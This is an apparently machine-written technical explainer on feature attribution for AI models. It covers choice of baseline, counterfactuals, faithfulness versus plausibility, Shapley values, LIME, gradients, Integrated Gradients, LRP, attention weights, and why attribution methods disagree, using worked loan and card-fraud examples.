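# How to tell which inputs, reasons and evidence an AI model relies on, and how to check the answer

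## What does it mean to say a model relied on an input?

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for estimating which parts of an input affected an AI model's output, and by how much. Engineers use it to catch models that respond to the wrong things, and lenders can use it to find the reasons they must give people they turn down. Checking whether the attribution scores are right is usually much harder than producing them. The first difficulty is establishing what the scores mean.

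A woman applies for a loan, and the bank feeds her income, savings, debts and payment history into a model. The model gives her a low score, so the bank turns her down. A loan officer tells her that the model rejected her because of her income. He might mean that she would have got the loan if her income had been higher and everything else unchanged, or that her income lowered her score more than anything else on the form. He might also mean that the model relies heavily on income for every applicant, or that people with her income actually default more often. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

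Attribution treats a model as a function that takes in features and returns an output. A feature is any part of the input that can receive a score, such as a column of the application form in this example, or a patch of pixels, a word or a whole passage for other models. An attribution is a set of scores, one per feature, for one output. Most methods compute these scores by dividing up the difference between the model's output for this applicant and its output for a baseline. The baseline is a reference input, or set of inputs, that represents the features being absent. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list common choices of baseline, including a row of zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data and, for pictures, a blurred copy.

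A "local" explanation covers one applicant's score, while a "global" explanation describes how the model treats applicants in general. The two can differ. A model may rely on income for almost everyone, yet income may contribute almost nothing to one person's score because hers is average.

Which inputs a model relied on also depends on which output one is explaining. Banks seldom act on a raw score. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender may accept a fairly risky customer if the interest rate is high enough, so a feature can change the estimated risk a lot without changing the decision. The scale of the output matters too. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares attributions for the same kind of credit model when the output is a probability of default, the logarithm of the odds, or a yes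 or no. On the log-odds scale, a feature's attribution depends only on its own value, average and weight, while on the other two scales it also depends on the applicant's other features.

### Why reading the weights does not settle it

One might expect all this to clear up once the model is simple enough to read. So suppose the whole model fits on one line, as in this example adapted from Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021), in *Do not explain without context*:

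score = 5/3 × income + 2/3 × savings

The applicant has an income of 40 and savings of 35 (the units don't matter), which gives her a score of 90. When a model only adds up weighted features, the natural measure of a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the baseline value. Here are the contributions of her income and savings against two baselines, the average customer who defaulted and the average customer who repaid.

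| | Applicant | Average defaulter | Average repayer | Contribution against defaulter | Contribution against repayer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 40 | 25 | 75 | +25.0 | −58.3 |
| Savings | 35 | 40 | 60 | −3.3 | −16.7 |
| Score | 90 | 68.3 | 165 | +21.7 | −75.0 |

Her income is the strongest part of her application when she is compared with the defaulter, but the weakest when she is compared with the repayer. The model is fully known, and the arithmetic is correct in both columns.

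The weights themselves, 5/3 and 2/3, don't solve this problem. Researchers sometimes treat a linear model's weights as the correct attribution, but Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object that this gives every applicant the same explanation, whatever she wrote on the form. The weights may be an adequate description of the model, but they don't explain an individual applicant's score.

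The question "How much did her income matter?" is incomplete until we specify what we are comparing against, how the input changes, and which inputs the comparison covers.

The choice of baseline matters just as much in a realistic model. Woźnica and colleagues trained one on a public credit dataset with ten variables and explained a single applicant's score against three different baselines. Monthly income ranked first when the baseline was all applicants or only customers who had repaid. When the baseline was customers who had defaulted, income ranked below the number of payments over 90 days late and the use of revolving credit, such as credit cards. The score for revolving credit also changed sign depending on the baseline. They advise choosing the baseline that fits the question, so someone who wants to know how to get a loan should be compared with people who repaid. That seems right,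 but the choice depends on that person's purpose, which can't be learned by inspecting the model.

American lenders have to make this choice. Federal rules require them to give rejected applicants the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on those notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, says a lender with a scoring system may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed. Both methods follow the rules, but they can give different reasons. Suppose that one in five applicants in the example above repays. The average applicant then has an income of 35 and savings of 44, and a lender who used the whole pool would cite her savings, the only factor on which she is below average. If the applicants who only just pass look more like the repayers, a lender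 who used that group would cite her income.

A counterfactual is an edited input, used to find out what the model would have done if the input had been different. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the standard example, in which a bank refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. Anyone who can run the model can test this claim by changing the income and running it again. A counterfactual also identifies a change that would alter the decision, which importance scores don't. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine a customer who learns that income and loan amount were the two most important features in her refusal. She still can't tell whether changing one would get her the loan, whether she would have to change both, or whether even that would fail.

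But counterfactuals can also give more than one reason for a decision. If the pass mark in the example is 120, the applicant would pass with an income of 58, savings of 80, or some mixture of the two. Fernández-Loría and colleagues describe a fraud system that flags a card payment that came from abroad and went to a casino. If changing either fact alone would have made the system let the payment through, each fact is a correct explanation on its own.

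Another problem with edits is that features are often correlated. Someone who earns 50% more probably has different savings and perhaps a different job, so changing income alone can create an applicant unlike any in the model's training data. Such an input is called out of distribution, and the model's output for it may be a poor guide to how it treats real people. The problem is worse with images and text, because removing a feature means putting something in its place, and the replacement may itself affect the output.

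The last addition, "over which inputs", covers both whose score is being explained and how far from her actual inputs one looks. Changing her income slightly and replacing it with the average income are different experiments, and they can give different answers if the function is curved. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The team trained a small neural network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather scientists use as a textbook case of chaos. The network was extremely accurate (R² of 0.9999), and because the equations are known, the team could calculate reference attributions from the physics without using the network. They needed three references. The first measures the response to a tiny change in an input, the second weights that response by the size of the input, and the third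 adds up responses along a path from a chosen baseline. Each attribution method they tested grouped with the reference that shared its definition. The correlation between the tiny-change scores and the size-weighted scores was close to zero when the signs of the scores were taken into account.

Higgs and colleagues conclude that no single true explanation exists even with three inputs and known equations, which is about as favourable a setting as one could ask for. Sarpong and Commey reach the same view mathematically: "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." Researchers also use many different methods in practice. In a survey of researchers for *Position* (2026), 34 responses contained 24 mentions of feature attribution, spread over 16 methods.

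Attribution is still not arbitrary, because every number in the table is the exact answer to a specific question. But even in a readable model, no single attribution is correct until someone has chosen the question. Large models add a practical problem, because even with the question fixed, the exact answer may take too much computation to find or may depend on edits that nobody can make cleanly.

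### Right about the world, or right about the model

The last thing the loan officer might mean, that people on her income really do default more often, is a claim about borrowers, and it could be true even if the model ignores income. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) makes a similar distinction between two kinds of ground truth: which features are really responsible for the outcome in the process that generated the data, and which features influenced the model's prediction, whether or not that influence was sensible.

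*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that learns to detect cancer from X-rays, some from a general hospital and some from a cancer centre that puts a timestamp in the corner of its images. Because the timestamp is correlated with cancer, the model may learn to use it. If it does, an attribution that highlighted the tumour would correctly locate the disease but misidentify what the model relied on, and the engineers would miss the fault they were looking for.

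Accurate predictions do not guarantee that a network's attributions match the physical ones. In the Lorenz experiment, the two could differ most in the regions where the network forecast best.

Some methods fit one notion better and some fit the other. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compared two versions of the Shapley value, which averages a feature's effect over all the orders in which features could be added. To fill in the features not yet added, the "interventional" version draws values independently of the features already present, while the "observational" version draws values that are likely given those features. The team trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. The interventional version gave body mass index a score of zero, but the observational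 version gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model uses.

That is a mistake if the question is "what did this model use?", but Chen and colleagues argue that it can still be useful, for instance to spot a model that is reconstructing a sensitive feature its makers had deliberately excluded. They also ran two tests. On loan data, changing the features that the interventional version ranked highest cut an applicant's predicted risk much faster than changing those the observational version ranked highest. On gene data from leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational version found more of the 40. The loan result should count for less, because the test moved features to their average in a model that is linear in the log-odds, which is almost exactly what the interventional scores measure. The gene result is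 more informative, since a biologist wants to know about the genes and doesn't much care which of several correlated ones a particular model picked.

Anyone auditing a model, though, needs to know what the model itself used. Under the CFPB commentary, lenders must likewise disclose the factors their system actually scored, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant cannot see how those factors relate to creditworthiness. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that claims about the world, by contrast, require knowledge of what causes what in the process behind the data, and that current attribution methods cannot supply it.

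### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it is true to what moved the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. For example, "low income" sounds like a good reason to refuse a loan whether or not the model used it, while "age of automobile" sounds like a poor one but may be the reason the model used. The usual reference for the distinction is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg took the two terms from earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter and argued that researchers kept mixing them up.

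They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge is probably worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because people who already knew how the model reached its output would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without describing how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve.

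The confusion has affected which methods people prefer. Zhou and colleagues mention SmoothGrad, a technique for highlighting the important pixels in an image, which was promoted as producing less noisy maps than the plain method. Nobody had established whether a correct map should be smooth. Rawal and colleagues cite a count of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, one in three of which offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

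Plausibility still matters, because a faithful explanation doesn't help a rejected applicant if nobody can understand it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats matching the model and improving people's understanding as separate steps, and an explanation has to achieve both. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They prefer to assess how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs.

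### Ways to check

With no answer key for a real model, researchers test attributions indirectly. There are five main kinds of check.

- Deletion. Remove the features with the highest scores and see whether the output changes. This can mislead when either of two features would have been enough, because removing the first one then changes nothing. What fills the gap matters as well: *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that a different filling can change which method comes out best.
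- Randomisation. Scramble the model's weights, or train it on shuffled labels, and see whether the attribution changes. If it hardly does, it cannot owe much to what the model learned.
- Planted answers. Build the data so that one feature has to matter. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the labels of bird photographs and then altered the images in one class, for example with a watermark, so that any model with high accuracy must have used the alteration.
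- Controlled experiments. Change one thing, hold the rest fixed and compare the outputs. This is the most direct check, but it only works for influences that somebody thought of beforehand.
- Prediction. Give the explanation to a person or a program and measure how well they can then predict the model's output.

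## How do attribution methods compute their scores?

How to interpret a failed check depends partly on how the method computed its scores. Two tiny models can show most of the differences between methods. Both are versions of the card-fraud system with two yes-or-no inputs, whether a payment came from abroad and whether it went to a casino. The AND version flags a payment only when both are true, and the OR version flags it when at least one is true. Each model outputs 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise.

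The payment being explained came from abroad and went to a casino, so both inputs are 1, and both versions flag it. The baseline is a domestic payment to an ordinary shop, so both inputs are 0, and neither version flags it. In both versions the output rises from 0 to 1, and the scores have to account for that rise.

### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method is to set one feature to its baseline value, leave the rest alone, run the model again and record how far the output falls. The result is the leave-one-out score. With f for the model and x for the input:

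score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i at its baseline value)

For AND, removing either fact cancels the flag, so each fact scores 1. For OR, removing either fact changes nothing because the other still triggers the flag, so each scores 0.

These numbers correctly describe what would happen if one feature alone were absent, and computing them takes only one extra run of the model per feature. But they divide credit oddly, since the AND scores add up to 2 although the output rose by only 1, and the OR scores add up to 0. The OR result is more dangerous because a reader could conclude that neither fact mattered. Text has a lot of this redundancy. If a review calls a film dull in one sentence and boring in the next, deleting either word may leave the predicted rating unchanged. Deleting words in pairs would detect this, but a 1,000-word document has 499,500 pairs, and three words can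 be redundant just as easily as two.

What the leave-one-out scores lack here is completeness. A method is complete if its scores always add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline, x′:

sum of scores = f(x) − f(x′)

If there are several baselines, their average output replaces f(x′). Another property, linearity, concerns models built from other models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it for a model that is a weighted sum of two others, a × f₁ + b × f₂. Each feature's score should be the same weighted sum of its scores for f₁ and f₂, so a bank that averages two credit models could average their attributions too. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) uses a narrower version for models that add up a separate function of each feature. In these models, a feature should get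 the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Leave-one-out scores are linear in both senses.

### Averaging over every order

Shapley values are complete as well as linear. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a payoff among players who had earned it together. When they are applied to a model, the features are the players. The calculation starts with every feature at its baseline value, switches the features to their actual values one at a time, and credits each with the change in output when it is switched. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order.

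Under AND, the first fact added changes nothing and the second raises the output to 1. Each fact comes second in one of the two orders, so each scores ½. Under OR, the first fact raises the output to 1 and the second changes nothing, so each again scores ½.

The scores now add up to 1 in both cases, but they are the same for both systems. A cardholder could tell from the leave-one-out scores, but not from the Shapley values, whether one of the facts would have been enough for the flag or whether it took both.

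An equivalent formula averages over sets of features instead of orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the score of feature i, n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of the other features. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their actual values and the rest are absent. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

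With n features there are 2ⁿ sets, so 20 features need more than a million runs. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 features, so working through even one order of them takes 10,000 runs. Almost everyone therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample.

The best-known version is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Part of its appeal was a theorem that only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The scores must add up to the right total, an absent feature must score nothing, and if a model changes so that a feature's contribution never falls, its score must not fall either. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) gave a counterexample in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Their model multiplies three inputs, all equal to 1, and the scoring method always switches them on in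 the same order. The last input gets the whole score and the other two get nothing, yet all three conditions hold. Adding a symmetry condition, under which interchangeable features get equal scores, repairs the theorem, and *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) gives the full proof. But the theorem applies only after someone has defined v(S), which requires deciding how to represent an absent feature.

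### What stands in for an absent feature

The table shows the Shapley values for the same flagged payment in the AND system under four different baselines. In the two rows with random baselines, half of all payments come from abroad and half go to casinos.

| Baseline | Abroad | Casino | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic payment, ordinary shop | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Foreign payment, ordinary shop | 0 | 1 | 1 |
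| Random payment, where the two facts always occur together | ¼ | ¼ | ½ |
| Random payment, where the two facts are independent | ⅜ | ⅜ | ¾ |

When the baseline is a foreign payment to a shop, "abroad" scores zero because the payment being explained is also foreign. The last two rows adapt an example from Sundararajan and Najmi. Their totals also differ, because the system flags half of all payments when the facts always occur together and only a quarter when they are independent.

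This sensitivity can be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that a lender explaining a refusal could pick a baseline that matches the applicant on whatever she can't change, such as her age. The method then assigns all the credit to things she can change.

Words are harder to replace, because no word is neutral. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, trained a classifier that labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Shapley values score "plot" by comparing texts that contain it with texts that have a substitute in its place, and other absent words get substitutes too. In one comparison, the model gave "plot is fun but brief" a 3% chance of being negative and "practice is fun but brief" a 51% chance, so the substitute had a large effect of its own. Shapley values computed this way usually ranked "fun" among the two most influential words, although it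 came last in Lu's reference ranking. Lu chose that reference by testing candidate rankings that language researchers had proposed, so it should be treated with some caution.

The observational version of the Shapley value fills the gaps with values that are likely given the remaining features, which causes a different problem. In another example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model computes x + y². Almost all the data have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but the input to explain is a rare one with x = 5 and y = 5. The output is 30, against an average of about 3.5. On their own, x accounts for 4 of the difference and y² for 22.5. But in this data x is 5 exactly when y is 5, so the observational method gives x and y 13.25 each. The scores are still complete, but they break the narrower form of linearity.

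Real data often contains rare values. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model that used only three of the ten variables, but the observational method still gave nonzero scores to the other seven. When they added a tiny amount of noise so that no two patients shared a value, the method gave all ten variables identical scores.

### Fitting a simpler model nearby

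LIME, another widely used method, also works by running the model on altered inputs, but it gets its scores by fitting a line. It switches random sets of features off, records the model's output each time, and gives more weight to the altered inputs that are closer to the original. Then it fits a linear model

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

where each z is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The fit minimises the weighted squared gap between g and the real model, usually with a penalty for complexity. The coefficients are the scores. For images, a feature is normally a patch of similar pixels, and switching it off means painting over it.

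Suppose the weight halves with each feature removed. In the fraud example, the original payment then has a weight of 1, the two payments with one fact removed have weights of ½ each, and the baseline has a weight of ¼. Without a penalty, the best-fitting line gives each fact a score of ⅔ under AND and ⅓ under OR. If the weights fell off much faster, the scores would approach the leave-one-out values, which are 1 under AND and 0 under OR. If all four payments had equal weights, the scores would be ½ in both cases, the same as the Shapley values. LIME's scores therefore depend on how quickly the weights fall off, and its designers chose the usual settings by rule of thumb.

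Lundberg and Lee worked out which weighting makes the fitted coefficients equal the Shapley values. An altered input with k of its n features present should get the weight

(n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight becomes infinite when all the features are present or all are absent, which forces the line to pass exactly through the actual output and the baseline output. That is what makes the scores complete. They called the method Kernel SHAP, and it needs fewer runs than estimating each feature's Shapley value separately.

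Both methods work on any model that one can run, including one available only through a company's interface. But a linear model can't represent an interaction between features, so the coefficients for an AND and an OR differ only in size, which doesn't show which logic the model uses. The number of altered inputs also affects the scores. In their benchmark on black-and-white images, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues ran LIME with 1,500 altered inputs per image and Kernel SHAP with 25. With so few, some of the variation in Kernel SHAP's scores may come from which inputs were drawn.

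### Gradients

Anyone with access to a neural network's weights can avoid most of those runs. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature,

score of feature i = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives it for every feature at once, and no baseline is needed. Many people multiply the gradient by the feature's value, by analogy with the terms of a linear model.

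Gradients need inputs that can vary smoothly, so we write AND as x₁ × x₂ and OR as x₁ + x₂ − x₁ × x₂. At the flagged payment, the gradients are 1 and 1 for AND and 0 and 0 for OR. These match the leave-one-out scores because both functions are linear in each input, but the two methods can disagree on other functions. For example, a credit score might rise with savings up to a cap and then stay flat. For an applicant well above the cap, the gradient for savings is zero, even if she would have been refused without them.

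Sundararajan and colleagues give the smallest version of this case, a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline of 0. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

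As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to its actual value. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying that by the distance, 2, gives a score of 1. In the fraud example, the method gives ½ to each fact under both AND and OR. Integrated Gradients is linear, and it is complete because adding up the rates of change along a path gives the total change.

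A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the total within 5% of the right value, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. Completeness means the scores should add up to the change in output, so if they don't, the user needs more steps. The method also helped the researchers find that a model for sorting questions by the type of answer they needed had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry model, atoms with different neighbours got identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the model's design.

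Shapley values and Integrated Gradients agree on the fraud example but often differ elsewhere. For example, a model might output the smaller of its two inputs. If the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because that input is the smaller one at every point on the line. Shapley values split the credit equally between the two inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

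The formula multiplies by the distance from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. With the usual black baseline for images, a black pixel scores zero even when the model recognises an animal by its black stripes. For text, the usual baseline is a vector of zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word.

Newer methods for language models build on gradients. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) measure how each token (a word or piece of a word) affects the probabilities the model gives to all possible next tokens, instead of only the score of the one it chose. They tested the rankings on six language models by removing tokens, and their methods beat established gradient-based ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds second derivatives, which measure how the gradient itself changes, to detect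 influence that the gradient misses where it is close to zero.

### Passing credit back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output and divides it among the neurons in the layer before, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons that feed it, and so on back to the input. In the basic rule, neuron j passes to neuron i the share

Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σ aₖwₖⱼ

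where Rⱼ is the relevance that neuron j received, aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between them, and the sum covers every neuron that feeds j. Nothing is lost on the way, so the scores add up to the output. LRP is therefore complete whenever the output at the baseline is zero. It takes about as long as computing a gradient, and it shows where in the network the credit went as well as where it ended up.

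The drawback is that the scores depend on the network's structure. Sundararajan and colleagues built two networks that compute the same function. Both take x₁, subtract 1 and x₂, and replace negative results with zero, but one subtracts the 1 at the final step and the other subtracts it from x₁ first. With inputs of 3 and 1, both output 1. In the network that subtracts the 1 last, the inputs contribute 3 and −1 to the final sum, so LRP splits the output in that ratio and gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the other, the inputs contribute 2 and −1, which are also their LRP scores. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Getting different explanations for models with identical behaviour should probably concern someone who wants to explain decisions, but may not concern an engineer studying the mechanism.

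Researchers still use LRP on language models. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP, a version adapted to these models, to find which parts of a prompt help a model write optimisation algorithms.

| Method | AND | OR | Complete? | Linear? | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | Yes | One run per feature |
| Shapley values, fixed or random baseline | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | Yes | Yes | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample |
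| LIME, weights halving | ⅔, ⅔ | ⅓, ⅓ | No | Only with fixed samples and every feature kept | Often 1,000 runs or more |
| Gradient | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No | Yes | One backward pass |
| Integrated Gradients | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | Yes | Yes | Usually 20 to 300 gradients |
| LRP | Depends on wiring | Depends on wiring | If the baseline output is 0 | Not guaranteed | One backward pass |

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that attribution methods with both completeness and linearity can do no better than guessing on some common questions about a model, even though both properties sound desirable.

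### Attention weights

Many text models compute something that already looks like an attribution. An attention layer gives each position in the text a weight αₜ, with all the weights positive and adding up to 1, and passes on a weighted average of the vectors hₜ that represent those positions:

h = α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + αₜhₜ

Attention weights require no extra computation, and a heat map of them often looks sensible. They don't satisfy completeness, because they add up to 1 whatever the output is. Linearity doesn't apply to them, because a combination of two models has no single set of attention weights.

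Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words were responsible for an output. Their main model was a recurrent network that read the text in both directions before the attention layer. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, and the correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores was about 0.3. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, these correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.14. Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed much better with each other. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, attention and gradients correlated at about 0.65 on the film reviews. The correlation was probably lower in the recurrent network because each position's vector already contains information from the surrounding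 words, so the weight on a position doesn't measure the influence of that word alone.

They also changed the attention weights while holding the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model put much of its attention on "waste". Moving that attention to "was" left the output at 0.01. Across many reviews, they found weights that were almost as different as possible from the originals but hardly changed the prediction. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicated a positive case and moving attention off them did change the output.

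In their reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) found the correlations convincing but objected to the swapped weights. The parts of a model that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest, so finding substitute weights separately for each text doesn't show that any trained model would produce them. They therefore trained whole models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights changed less than in the earlier experiment. They also retrained the model with all attention weights set equal. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could hardly explain anything there.

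In their most interesting test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the attention weights to a simpler model that saw each word without its context. On the diabetes notes, that model scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, 0.503 with the adversarial model's weights and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights evidently contain real information about which words matter for the task, but this doesn't show that the original model relied on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible explanation or a faithful one, and that their results should worry anyone looking for a single faithful explanation.

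The type of task also matters. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, trained models with equal attention weights on single texts and on pairs of texts. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on film reviews. It fell by 41.8 points on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, to about 34%, roughly the result of guessing among the three possible answers. They argue that with a single text, attention only turns parts of the signal up or down, and the rest of the network can compensate. With pairs, the weights also depend on the other text. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports results consistent with this difference. Training a model to attend elsewhere worked for classifying texts but failed for question answering and sentence pairs.

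That drop shows that the attention layer is necessary, but not that a word with twice the weight had twice the influence. In the basic paired model, the second sentence reaches the output only through the attention weights, so fixing them at equal values prevents that sentence from affecting the output. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention weights correlated only modestly with gradients and leave-one-out scores on paired texts too, at around 0.4 for sentence pairs and 0.2 or less for questions about news articles.

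Most of this evidence came from small recurrent classifiers. Today's language models have many attention heads in every layer, each with its own weights, and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 has 672 heads in total. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the question as contested, but recent work mostly treats raw attention weights as a source of hypotheses. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces how researchers moved from looking at attention maps to altering the heads and observing the effects.

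Attention weights can mislead because a high weight on a small vector adds very little to the layer's output. Language models often put a lot of attention on the first token of a text, whatever it is. *Contribution Weights* (2026) multiplies each attention weight by the relative size of the vector it applies to and by how closely that vector's direction matches that of the layer's output. The first token contributes very little by this measure. In tests that intervene on the model, the adjusted weights identify critical tokens better than attention weights do.

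Attention can also be nearly the same whether a model succeeds or fails. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines models that have been told not to use a particular word. In the hardest cases, the share of attention on the forbidden word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it succeeded, and the share on "do not" was 0.006 either way.

Attention weights are still useful for predicting the results of ablation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses attention to estimate how removing part of an image would change a model's answer, without removing it each time. It argues that attention controls how much of each image region gets through to the text, so the weights can correlate with ablation effects even though they don't equal them.

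## Why do methods disagree, and can theory settle which is right?

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often run into conflicting explanations.

They cared about which features came top, in what order, and whether each one pushed the output up or down. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against refusal under another. Different numbers didn't bother them. Nearly all said that scores from different methods aren't comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a fitted line while SHAP divides the output among the features.

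Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, compares the k highest-scoring features in two explanations:

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists, sign agreement counts it only if it has the same sign in both lists, and signed rank agreement requires both. Suppose one method lists income (+), savings (−) and debts (−), and another lists savings (−), income (+) and age (+). Feature agreement and sign agreement are both ⅔, but rank agreement is 0. The last two measures are the rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, both computed over a set of features that the user picks.

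The team then compared six methods: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. One test used a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of 4,937 defendants whom a commercial scoring system had labelled high or low risk. Although the network had only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants, meaning that the inputs one method ranked high tended to be those the other ranked low. On a classifier of news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, which scored the same patches, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

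Sampling noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled. For the defendants, they ran Kernel SHAP on all 128 combinations of features.

On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. The gradient multiplied by the input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. But the methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with those in the second. Only the second pair accounts for the feature's size or its distance from a baseline. Higgs and colleagues found the same division in their weather network. So a good part of the disagreement arises because the methods measure different things.

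People who see only the scores have little way of knowing this. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. When the two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered, and the gradient multiplied by the input only 7.0% of the times it was offered. In about a third of their justifications, participants cited the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said the explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

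### Why agreement would prove little

A vote among the methods is not a reliable way to settle a conflict, since methods can agree because they share a definition, as when Shapley values and Integrated Gradients give the AND and OR fraud systems identical scores.

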